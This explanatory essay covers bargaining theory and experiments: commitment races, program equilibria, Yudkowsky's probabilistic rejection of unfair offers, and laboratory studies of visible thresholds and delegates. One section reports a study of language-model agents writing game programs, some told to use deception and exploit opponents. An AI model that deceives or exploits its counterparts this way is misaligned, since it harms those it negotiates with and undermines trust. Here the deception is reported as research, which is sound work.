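1. They begin with 50% each. Each side allows the other only 49%, so it destroys 1% of the pie from the other's share.
2. Each side is now 2% short of its demand. For every 1% that it is short, it destroys a further 0.5% from the other's share.
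3. This leaves both sides with less, so they destroy a little more, and so on. They end up with 47% each.

The second step makes greedy demands risky by adding an extra punishment, which can outweigh what a side gains from such a demand. Without it, a side could demand 70%, get it if the other side asked for only 30%, and otherwise still keep everything the other side was willing to allow.

For small overlaps, the rule is much better than losing the whole pie. But the losses grow quickly with the overlap. Two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and two demands of 70% would leave nothing, so the proposal relies on each side making a good guess about what the other considers fair.

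Four days after posting, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment: give in to an opponent with an unconditional ultimatum if the opponent adopted it without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside. It allows a deal with opponents who would otherwise refuse everything, and it can't encourage ultimatums, because it excludes anyone who knew about it. But if many agents reason this way, an agent can do very well by binding itself to an extreme demand without thinking about how others will respond, which again rewards committing early and in ignorance. The author still thought that the rule might stop small overlaps from turning into disasters, but no longer thought that it would remove careful agents' reasons to race to commit.

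### Programs that read each other

Two programs that read each other's code form a *program equilibrium* if neither side could do better by replacing only its own program.

A well-known program, which DiGiovanni credits to McAfee, cooperates if the other player's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither wants to switch. If the players could choose only between cooperating and defecting, both would defect.

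The program fails if the other program differs by a single space, but programs that simulate each other, like those of DiGiovanni and Clifton, can be less strict. None of this requires an unusual decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory can submit such a program, because the other program reads it and responds to it, which is an ordinary causal effect.

The same method can enforce very unequal deals. In a ten-round game, the programs could have the first player defect in six rounds while the second cooperates, and have both cooperate in the other four. The first player then gets 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42 and the second gets 4 × 3 = 12. If either program isn't the one the other expects, the other defects in every round, which limits the deviating player to 10. The second player would rather have 12 than 10, so this is a program equilibrium. The reverse deal, with 12 for the first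 player and 42 for the second, is also an equilibrium, as is full cooperation, with 30 for each.

Programs can enforce any division of a pie of 10 by demanding everything if the other program isn't the expected one. But the sides still have to choose which programs to submit. If one submits a program for a 7–3 division and the other submits one for 3–7, neither is the program the other checks for, so both demand everything and both sides get nothing, as they did with fixed demands of 7. DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems, where everybody prefers the same outcome and only needs a way to enforce it, from bargaining problems, where they prefer different outcomes. Programs that read each other are a good solution to collective action problems but don't solve bargaining problems.

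### Language models that write the programs

In December 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner reported how language models play such games when they write the programs themselves. They had pairs of agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs for two games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of that colour.

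Each match had ten stages. At every stage, an agent first described its strategy in words and then wrote a Python program, which received the opponent's code as an input and played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, the agent could study the opponent's last one and the results so far. The researchers repeated each match ten times, with agents that had one of three instructions:

- maximise your own score
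- maximise your own score without deceiving or exploiting the opponent
- maximise your own score and use deception where it helps

All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents, so those agents were exploited, but only moderately. Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents, although they tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Cooperative agents focused mostly on defence. Another language model, GPT-4o, produced these descriptions by comparing each new program with the opponent's previous one. It classified only 9.9% of the programs after the first stage as independent of what the opponent had done.

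The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage, then relied more on how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from reciprocity over repeated rounds, which doesn't require access to the opponent's code.

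Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate which types of agent would spread in a population where successful types multiply. In the Coin Game, agents that maximised their own score took over whatever the starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, and the starting mix determined which emerged. Both games have an obvious fair outcome that treats the two players alike, so they don't test whether models could agree on a split when each has a different idea of what is fair.

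## Refusing unfair offers with a calculated probability

If a responder is known to accept anything, proposers will offer it 1 out of a pie of 10, even if it considers half fair. If it instead refuses everything below 5, a proposer who honestly thinks 4.90 is fair will get nothing, and so will the responder. Yudkowsky answered the worry about commitment races with a policy between these two, which is to accept an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. The responder has to publish this policy, or at least be predictable, because the policy can only influence proposers who expect it.

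### Deriving the probability

Let *S* be the size of the pie and *F* the share that the responder considers fair. A proposer who offers *F* keeps *S* − *F* for certain. One who offers a smaller amount *x* keeps *S* − *x* if the responder accepts and gets nothing otherwise. If the responder accepts with probability *q*, the low offer earns the proposer *q*(*S* − *x*) on average. That is less than the fair offer would earn as long as

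*q* < (*S* − *F*)/(*S* − *x*).

So the responder accepts any offer of *F* or more, and accepts a lower offer with a probability slightly under this limit. If the pie is 12 and the fair share is 6, an offer of 5 leaves the proposer with 7, so the responder accepts it slightly less than 6/7 of the time.

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of splitting a pie of 10, where a fair share is 5. The responder accepts an offer of 4 about 83% of the time. The proposer then averages 4.98, just under the 5 it could have had by offering a fair split, and the responder averages 3.32. If the responder rejected every offer below 5, an offer of 4 would leave both with nothing.

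The table uses a slightly larger penalty, which costs the proposer 0.1 on average for every unit by which the offer falls short.

| Offer | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | always | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 81.7% of the time | 4.9 | 3.27 |
| 3 | 68.6% | 4.8 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 58.8% | 4.7 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 51.1% | 4.6 | 0.51 |

Without any penalty, the proposer would average 5 whatever it offered, so it could offer 1 at no loss and leave the responder with an average of about 0.56.

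If the proposer can get *w* elsewhere after a refusal, the responder must subtract *w* from both the numerator and the denominator of the limit. Suppose *w* is 2 and both sides consider it fair to split the remaining 8 equally, giving the responder 4 and the proposer 6. The responder can then accept an offer of 3 at most 4/5 of the time. At the uncorrected limit of 6/7, the proposer would average about 6.3 from this unfair offer, more than the 6 from a fair one.

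The responder also has to know how much the proposer stands to gain, which is a problem for buyers. Suppose the good is worth $30 to the buyer and costs the seller $20, but the buyer believes it costs the seller $18. The buyer considers $24 fair, which would earn the seller $4. At a price of $30, the buyer thinks the seller is making $12 and accepts just under half the time. The seller is really making $10, so it averages almost $5 and prefers to charge $30. A buyer who isn't sure of the seller's cost should therefore accept high prices less often than it would if it were sure of its best guess.

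### Where the idea came from

Yudkowsky was responding to a result about lying. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argued that any bargaining system that always picks an efficient outcome is exploitable by liars in some situations. An outcome is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. *Lying in negotiations* claims more generally that all bargaining solutions are as vulnerable to lying as they could be. A party who knows the other's preferences can get the outcome it wants by pretending to have preferences that lead to it.

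Yudkowsky's solution was to give up some efficiency. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he considers a four-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

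Suppose the first player considers 12–12 fair, but the second will only agree to defect once, which gives 9–14. Accepting that would encourage everyone to ask for the same deal. But the first player can safely accept 10–11, because the second would have done better with 12–12. If the second player honestly believes that 11–13 is fair, it can also safely accept 10–11, because the first would have done better with 11–13. Both do better than the 8 they would get from defecting throughout.

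The 2013 post relied on the two sides finding a compromise of this kind, but refusing at random turns any offer into one. For example, the first player could accept 9–14 with a probability just under 2/3 and otherwise defect throughout. The second player would then average just under 12 and the first about 8.7. The first player would get 10 from 10–11, so a negotiated compromise may still be better when there is one.

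In the comments, Armstrong suggested leaving out the penalty, so that each side gets what the other considers its fair share. If one party thinks a pie of 10 should be split 5–5 and the other thinks it should be 4–6, they get 4 and 5, and only one unit is wasted. But the second party could claim 9 and still get its 5, while the first would be left with 1. Another commenter pointed out that a slightly spiteful party would do this. Even a tiny penalty gives such a party a reason not to inflate its claim.

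### Small disagreements

The main benefit of the policy is that parties who disagree slightly about fairness still usually trade. Suppose a proposer offers 5 out of 10, which it considers fair, but the responder thinks it deserves a larger amount, *F*. The responder accepts with a probability just under (10 − *F*)/5, which is 96% if *F* is 5.2, 80% if *F* is 6, and 40% if *F* is 8. If the responder instead refused every offer below *F*, the deal would fail in all three cases.

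*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) models the idea formally with an example in which both sides want a little too much. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so full cooperation earns each of them 1. Each thinks it should have to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would earn it 1.1 and the other 0.8. It therefore allows the other 0.8, minus 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The players cooperate about 77% of the time and earn about 0.77 each. They lose nearly a quarter of the gains because of two fairly modest claims, but still do much better than if they had refused to cooperate at all.

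### Is a fixed threshold just as good?

A proposer who knows that the responder refuses everything below 5 will offer 5, and refusing with calculated probabilities can't get the responder more than that. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an online post about using the policy in real life, adds that the policy may even lead an over-optimistic proposer to try a lower offer. A proposer who offers 4 loses 5 against a fixed threshold, but almost nothing on average against the calculated probabilities.

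The formula is worth this risk if enough proposers will offer 4 whatever the responder's policy is, either by mistake or because they honestly disagree about what is fair. Compared with a fixed threshold, the responder earns about 3.3 more from each of these proposers and about 1.7 less from each proposer who would have offered 5 to a firm responder but offers 4 to this one. The formula therefore does better unless it tempts more than two proposers to lower their offers for every one who would have offered 4 anyway. A larger penalty tempts fewer proposers but also lowers the responder's earnings from honest disagreements.

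### Proposers who don't adapt

The commenter who compared the policy with a fixed threshold also imagines a proposer who says it fixed its offer at 2 before it knew whom it would face. The responder's policy can no longer change the offer, so refusing only loses the responder 2. Yudkowsky answers that the responder should refuse at the usual rate no matter how the offer came about. A proposer who fixes its offer at 2 then averages slightly less than 5 against such responders, so they give it no reason to fix its offer there.

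A responder may have reason to refuse unfair offers more often because other responders accept them too readily. Yudkowsky gives an example in which most responders accept an offer of 3 out of 10 with 70% probability, which earns the proposer 4.90 on average, but some soft responders accept it with 90% probability, which earns the proposer 6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart and more than one responder in 14 is soft, it earns more by offering everyone 3 than by offering everyone 5. If a fifth were soft, the others would have to accept offers of 3 less than 67% of the time to make them less profitable than offers of 5. But a single responder whose policy proposers can't observe has hardly any effect on what they offer, so each responder would rather let others do the refusing.

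People seem to refuse more often than the formula requires. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that about half of responders reject offers below 30% of the pie. A responder using the formula with *F* set to half the pie would refuse an offer of 20% only slightly more than 37.5% of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that the extra refusals may make sense if some people are known to accept low offers.

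DiGiovanni's objection still applies, because the other side may have committed to a greedy demand in the hope of meeting opponents who give in. The formula limits the loss, since a responder offered 2 still accepts more than half the time, but the remaining deals fail.

### Second offers and long relationships

The formula assumes that a refusal ends the bargaining. If the responder instead judges each new offer afresh, the proposer can offer 1, which the responder accepts about 5/9 of the time, and offer 1 again after a refusal. One of the two offers succeeds about 80% of the time, so the proposer averages about 7.2. The proposer does equally well if the responder insists on a fair offer after the first refusal, because the proposer can then offer 5.

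A responder who would accept a fair second offer therefore has to refuse every unfair first one. The responder could instead walk away for good after a refusal, but this rules out some sensible deals. A proposer might look for a better deal elsewhere, fail to find one, and come back with a better offer for honest reasons.

Parties who deal with each other regularly also bear the losses from repeated refusals. If a proposer offers 4 out of 10 in each of 100 deals, about 17 fail, so the responder earns about 333 instead of 400 and the proposer about 500 instead of 600. The same losses recur in the next 100 deals unless one of them changes its view of what is fair. A responder who lowers *F* in response to repeated low offers gives proposers a reason to keep making them. It would be safer to change *F* only in response to something the proposer can't influence, such as what other people in the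 same position have agreed on.

### Showing the dice

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who gave his boss a list of probabilities before his annual review. He would certainly stay if he got the top rating, and would stay with a probability of 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die, and stayed.

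These numbers don't come from the formula, which would depend on how much a lower rating saves the company. A 10% chance of losing the employee deters an unfairly average rating only if replacing him would cost more than ten times the saving. A commenter also warned that people in most workplaces would resent this sort of game, though this employee worked in financial risk analysis, where his colleagues were used to probabilities.

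He rolled the die in private because he didn't want to give his boss early notice if he lost. But when the roll is private, an employee who wants to stay can stay whatever the result, and a boss who suspects this has no reason to worry about the 10% chance. An employee who wants to leave could also blame the die. He offered to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the starting number for a random number generator, so that his boss could check the result afterwards, but his boss thought this unnecessary.

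Even with a fingerprint, the responder could have picked a number that gives the result it wants. It is better for both sides to contribute to the draw. The responder commits to a secret number, the proposer sends its own number with the offer, and the sum of the two determines the result. A program that neither side controls should then carry out the result. Otherwise, the responder may accept an offer that the draw required it to refuse.

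The proposer must not be able to predict the draw either. If it could, it would make the lowest offer the responder would accept on that draw. With a pie of 10, a fair share of 5 and whole-unit offers of at least 1, the proposer would keep about 7.7 on average instead of 5.

### Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

A responder who turns down an offer of 4 gives up 4, and a policy of doing so benefits the responder only if it leads proposers to offer more. Blackmail works in much the same way, and one commenter on the 2013 post called the penalty for unfairness "pure blackmail". This is awkward for people who recommend both Yudkowsky's policy and never giving in to threats, because a proposer who never gives in to threats would ignore the responder's policy.

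One possible test for a threat is whether it leaves the target worse off than if the two had never met. Blackmail leaves its victim worse off, but a proposer whose offer is refused gets nothing, just as it would have without a responder. By this test, neither refusing 4 nor refusing 8 in order to get 9 is a threat, yet most people would want to treat the two cases differently. The obvious difference is that the first responder is holding out for a fair share and the second for more than that, so whether a refusal is a threat depends on what is fair.

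A proposer can avoid the question by using the same arithmetic. If it considers 5 fair and meets a responder who refuses anything below 9, it can offer 9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time and 5 otherwise. The responder averages slightly less than 5, so it would do better by accepting a fair offer. Similarly, the target of the blackmailer with the market-crashing virus could pay slightly less than 60% of the time, which is too rarely to make the threat worthwhile. If the blackmailer loses nothing by carrying out a threat, any chance of payment makes the threat worth making, so the target should never pay.

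### What counts as fair

The derivation doesn't require *F* to be half. A responder who calls 8 out of 10 fair can use the same formula and accept an offer of 5 just under 40% of the time. A proposer who adapts will offer the responder 8. If all proposers adapted, the responder would do best to call almost the whole pie fair.

How far this works depends on how many do adapt. Suppose a share *a* of proposers read the responder's policy and offer *F*, while the others offer 5 regardless. Ignoring the small penalty, a responder with *F* of at least 5 earns on average

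*aF* + (1 − *a*)(10 − *F*).

This rises with *F* if *a* is more than half and falls if *a* is less than half. Yudkowsky replies that proposers should answer a claim of 8 with calculated probabilities of their own rather than adapt to it. If they do, a responder can't gain by claiming more or less than others think it deserves. That makes a shared idea of fairness stable, but it would also stabilize a shared belief that responders deserve 8.

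Given *F*, the formula removes the incentive to make unfair offers, but it doesn't determine *F*. The 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of fairness. Yudkowsky later suggested the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. In a deal between two people, each gets half of the gain. They still have to agree on how to measure the gain, and there is no natural scale for comparing how much the same dollar matters to two different people.

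Bargainers may also disagree about how a fair split should treat each person's costs. Suppose two people can earn 12 together, and the work costs one of them 3 and the other 1. They could split the money 6–6, or 7–5 so that each is left with 4 after costs, or 9–3 in proportion to their effort. If the one who works harder considers 9 fair and the other offers 6, the harder worker following the formula will refuse slightly more than half the time.

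*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) treats such differences over principles as a separate obstacle to cooperation, absent from purely cooperative games and simple social dilemmas but important in asymmetric bargaining. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that this obstacle remains even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent. Reading the other side's code may reveal which principle it uses, but knowing the principle is no reason to accept it.

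Bargainers can get some protection even if they don't agree on what is fair. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) describes changes to bargaining strategies that leave both sides at least as well off as before. If both make these changes, each gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome it likes least. Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure guarantees the same minimum when everyone uses it, but he didn't prove that each side would want to use it. Macé and colleagues prove this for their changes when the parties commit independently, can verify each other's commitments, and don't expect the change to make the other side more aggressive.

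The guarantee is most useful when failing to agree could lead to something like a war, which is worse for both sides than giving in completely. In the ultimatum game, the responder's least preferred efficient outcome is for the proposer to keep the whole pie, so the responder is guaranteed only 0, the same as it gets by refusing.

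## Laboratory experiments with announced thresholds

In theory, a responder who publishes a binding threshold can take almost the whole gain from a deal. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, gave students in Jena the chance to try this. There were 288 of them, and each pair had 12 euros to divide in whole euros. If they didn't agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so a deal added 10 euros to what the pair earned. The students kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner each time. The experiment had three versions, with 96 students in each:

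- **Hidden threshold.** The responder set a minimum acceptable offer, and the proposer made an offer without seeing it. This is the ordinary ultimatum game.
- **Visible threshold.** The proposer saw the minimum before making the offer. The responder could still raise it, but the computer blocked any deal below it.
- **Two commitments.** Both sides set a minimum share at the same time and saw each other's before the proposer made an offer. If the two minimums added up to more than 12, no deal was possible.

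If everyone cares only about money and prefers a deal when indifferent, the proposer keeps all 12 euros in the first version. In the second, the responder commits to a minimum of 10 and leaves the proposer with 2. The third should turn out like the second, because a proposer can only lose by committing. A proposer who waits can match whatever minimum the responder has set, but one who has committed to 6 gets only 2 if the responder's minimum is 7.

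No responder committed to 10 euros, and the average commitment was about 6.4. That average is probably half a euro too high, because the estimate treats a choice of 6 as anything from 6 to 6.99. The most common choice was an equal split. In the later rounds with a visible threshold, about 80% of responders committed to 5 or 6 euros, and most of the others to 7 or more. Proposers facing a hidden threshold had the same advantage of moving first but claimed much more for themselves, with about 80% of the experienced ones claiming at least 7 euros.

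| Version | Predicted: proposer, responder | Estimated for the last round: proposer, responder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden threshold | 12, 0 | 5.9, 3.6 |
| Visible threshold | 2, 10 | 5.7, 5.9 |
| Two commitments | 2, 10 | 6.1, 6.0 |

The estimates come from regressions, which is why those in the bottom row add up to slightly more than 12.

By the last round, responders earned 2.3 euros more when the threshold was visible than when it was hidden. Proposers earned about 0.2 euros less, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the responders' gain therefore came from deals that would otherwise have failed. Judging from the payoffs, only about three quarters of pairs agreed when the threshold was hidden, and this rate didn't improve with practice. In the other two versions, the agreement rate rose by 1 to 2 percentage points a round until almost every pair agreed.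 Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but their tests found no difference.

When both sides could commit, proposers also committed, and by the end nearly everyone chose 5 or 6. A proposer who is confident the responder will ask for 6 loses nothing by committing to the other 6. In the early rounds the two sides clashed more often, and over the whole experiment responders earned about 0.3 euros less per round than when only they could commit.

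Responders may have been right to make modest demands. If proposers always accept a commitment to 6, asking for 7 earns more on average only if at least 86% of proposers accept, asking for 9 only if more than two thirds do, and asking for 10 only if more than 60% do. But a proposer facing a demand for 10 gets 2 euros with or without a deal, so refusing costs them nothing. Nobody in the experiment tried 10, so we don't know how proposers would have reacted.

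### Why responders stopped at half

Chlaß and Miettinen consider four explanations. A dislike of unequal payoffs would make people avoid extreme splits, but it doesn't explain why committing responders were so much more modest than ordinary proposers. People may also make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little money. That fits the results of the first two versions but not the third, where proposers settled on 6 although waiting would have been at least as good against any responder.

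They find more support for reciprocity. In the model they use, people become spiteful when someone else's choice has made it impossible for them to get half. A spiteful player counts each euro the other side receives as a loss of *θ* euros.

1. A proposer who faces a commitment *c* above 6 values a deal at 12 − *c* − *θc* and a refusal at 2. The proposer therefore accepts only if *c* is at most 10/(1 + *θ*).
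2. A responder who receives an offer *x* below 6 values a deal at *x* − *θ*(12 − *x*). A refusal is worth −2*θ*, because the proposer still gets 2 euros. The responder therefore accepts only if *x* is at least 10*θ*/(1 + *θ*).

With *θ* = 2/3, responders accept 4 euros but proposers refuse any commitment above 6. That is close to what experienced players did in both versions.

In this model, the contrast comes entirely from the unequal no-deal payoffs. A spiteful proposer can refuse, keep 2 euros and leave the responder with nothing, while a spiteful responder who refuses gets nothing and leaves the proposer with 2. If both got nothing without a deal, the same *θ* would predict that whoever moves first takes 7, whether proposer or responder. Repeating the experiment with equal no-deal payoffs would therefore be a good test of the model, and a stronger one than the existing evidence, since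 Chlaß and Miettinen chose *θ* to fit the results. The model also can't explain the responders who kept committing to more than 6, or the proposers who seem to have gradually learned to accept such demands.

The fourth explanation is that people care about equal opportunities as well as equal payoffs. An ordinary proposer can choose among a dozen outcomes, while the responder can only say yes or no. People may feel that the side with fewer choices deserves more money as compensation. A visible threshold takes choices away from the proposer, so it weakens the responder's claim to compensation.

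To test this, the researchers gave the students a questionnaire about moral reasoning after the game. One score measured how much they relied on ideas such as equal rights and the social contract. Responders with higher scores set higher hidden thresholds, but the score made no difference when they could commit. Proposers with higher scores claimed less for themselves when they saw a low threshold. This effect shrank as the threshold rose and was estimated to be about zero at a threshold of 6.

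However, when thresholds were hidden, proposers with higher scores at first claimed *more* for themselves, and the estimated effect changed sign only in the last round. Each of these estimates is based on 48 people, and the researchers also tested several other moral attitudes and personal values, so the questionnaire results are suggestive at best.

### When responders choose how firmly to commit

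In the Jena experiment, the computer enforced every threshold. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders instead announced a minimum acceptable offer and chose the penalty they would pay for accepting less. As with the house buyer's forfeit, the penalty only works if it is larger than what the responder would gain by backing down.

Fewer than 40% of responders chose a penalty large enough to make their threshold fully credible. Proposers were more likely to give way and offered more when the penalty was that large, so most responders missed out on a better offer. Women and people who disliked inequality were especially likely to choose a penalty that was too small.

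One good reason for a small penalty would be to leave room for a deal in case the proposer also had a firm minimum. To test this, Chen and colleagues told some responders the proposer's minimum before they committed. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, this information had no effect on responders' commitments, which suggests that leaving room for a deal was not the reason. In Jena, however, responders committed to about a third of a euro less when proposers could commit too.

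### Sending a delegate

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play a single ultimatum game through delegates. The person sending the delegate set a fee for each amount the delegate might bring back and couldn't change these fees later. The fee came out of a separate budget, and the delegate earned nothing if there was no deal.

If the proposer can see how the delegate is paid, a responder should in theory pay the delegate only for getting the largest possible share, so that the delegate refuses anything less. No responder did this. Most paid more for larger shares, but the shares they rewarded were far below the maximum.

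Visible delegates still helped responders. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, reports that having a delegate raised responders' share of the money from 39.2% to 48.8% and lowered proposers' share from 49.2% to 39.4%. About 12% was lost to failed agreements in both cases. The delegate therefore moved money from the proposer to the responder, whereas the visible threshold in Jena mostly prevented failed deals.

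When the proposer couldn't see the payment scheme, sending a delegate *reduced* the responder's share. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute this to proposers expecting a delegate to accept tougher offers than the responder would. That expectation is reasonable, since the delegate earns nothing without a deal.

Proposers also earned more when they sent delegates, although they already move first and don't need them. When delegates were optional, 75% of proposers hired one. Fershtman and Gneezy favor the explanation that the delegate serves as a hostage. Rejecting a low offer punishes the greedy proposer but also costs the delegate their fee, so some responders accept offers they would otherwise refuse.

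### Refusing to look at the other side's demand

A bargainer can also commit by avoiding information. Poulsen tested this with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen, who played 15 rounds of a demand game. Each round had 100 points, worth about $3.60. The first player made a demand, then the second player did, and both got nothing if their demands totaled more than 100.

In the main version, the second player could commit in advance not to look at the first player's demand, to avoid having to adapt to a high one. The first player learned of that decision before making a demand. If the second player committed, both had to choose without knowing the other's demand, and an equal split was the obvious outcome.

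More than 60% of second players chose to look in the first round, but fewer than 15% did by the end. When second players refused to look, 90% of first players demanded exactly 50.

| | First player's average demand | First player earned | Second player earned | Deals that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second player chose to look | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 24% |
| Second player refused to look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 7% |

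Players who chose to look may have differed from those who didn't, so a safer comparison is between everyone in the main version and a separate group in which second players always saw the demand. Second players earned 34.6 points in that group and about 42 in the main version, including the rounds in which they looked. First players earned about 3 points less in the main version. Being able to refuse information therefore still helped second players, partly at first players' expense.

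Refusing to look helped only because the first player knew about it. In another version, first players didn't find out whether the second player had chosen to look, and they demanded about 60 on average either way. Second players who refused to look usually asked for about half, so the demands often clashed and they earned 21.4 points, compared with 33.7 for those who looked. Most second players worked this out, and 82% of choices in this version were to look.

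Second players learned more slowly when the better choice was to avoid information than when it was to seek it. Poulsen suggests that people arrive believing that information is good, which is true in most everyday decisions. First players showed little sign of resenting a refusal to look, demanding more than 50 in only 5 of the 382 cases.

Poulsen also describes an ultimatum experiment that he ran with Tan in 2006, in which proposers could choose whether to look at the responder's binding threshold. Many didn't look and offered half. Many who looked refused to hand over most of the money, even when the threshold left them no other way to get a deal. Responders set higher thresholds when proposers could look, but by much less than the theory predicts.

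### Did a visible commitment help its owner?

Three of the experiments give enough figures for a rough comparison. Shares are percentages of the total money, and the Jena figures are for the last round.

| Experiment | Owner's share without visible commitment | Owner's share with it | Predicted share with it | Losses from failed deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chlaß and Miettinen: visible threshold | 30% | 49% | 83% | about 25% of deals, falling to about 4% |
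| Fershtman and Gneezy: visible delegate | 39% | 49% | nearly 100% | about 12% of the money in both cases |
| Poulsen: option not to look | 35% | 42% | 50% | 16% of deals, falling to 12% |

The commitment raised its owner's payoff in all three experiments, but only to about half of the money or slightly less. People came closest to the predicted outcome in Poulsen's game, where it was an equal split. In the other two, they used the commitment to stop the other side from taking more than half and rarely tried to get much more than half themselves.

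Failed deals became less common or stayed about the same. In theory, commitment can make them more common when each side has private information. Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014) tested a model of this in *To Commit or not to Commit?* Two parties negotiate over paying for a public good without knowing each other's costs, and the model predicts that a commitment by one side makes agreement less likely. In the laboratory, this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for people who weren't simply maximising their payoffs. That doesn't show that commitment is safe when costs are private. The three experiments in the table don't show whether it is either, because everyone in them knew how much money there was to divide.

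Poulsen mentions two other experiments on when commitment works. In one, by Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters, a "dictator" could tax the returns on a "peasant's" investment. When the dictator had to commit to a tax rate first, the players earned twice as large a share of the available money, because peasants dared to invest. In the other, Morgan and Vardy charged followers a fee to see the leader's choice. Followers looked less often as the fee rose, but leaders kept their advantage when the fee was low, even though any fee could eliminate it under a strict reading of the theory.

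### Software agents and larger stakes

Chlaß and Miettinen compare their visible threshold to a 2006 experiment by Falk and Kosfeld in which an employer could restrict a worker's choices, and restricted workers put in less effort. If people resist a high threshold because they dislike being controlled, a program that only maximises its owner's money should behave differently. It would accept 3 euros rather than 2 however the offer came about, and a responder who knew this should commit to 9. The hostage effect should also differ with a program, because rejecting its offer costs nobody a fee.

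None of these experiments tested software, so it would be risky to assume that all software is like this. A language model trained on human writing might refuse unfair terms as people do, and an owner who resents an aggressive threshold can tell an agent to reject it.

The increase in agreement may not carry over to software agents either. In Jena, proposers who couldn't see a responder's threshold had to guess it and often guessed wrong, so showing it prevented failed deals. It would do the same for software agents whose owners had given them different hidden thresholds. But if every responder's program accepted any positive offer, there would be no failed deals to prevent, and a binding threshold would only transfer money from the proposer to the responder. Proposers facing such programs would have a good reason not to look at the threshold, because they would lose nearly everything if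 they did, while proposers in Jena lost almost nothing by seeing it.

The experiments also involved small sums. A proposer in Jena who refused a commitment to 7 gave up 3 euros, and with a pie of 12,000 euros the same refusal would cost 3,000. Many people would probably find that too expensive. The reciprocity model doesn't predict any change, though, because the harm to the responder grows as fast as the cost of refusing. Larger stakes would let responders ask for more only if people's willingness to pay for revenge didn't keep up with the sums involved. None of the experiments described here varied the stakes.
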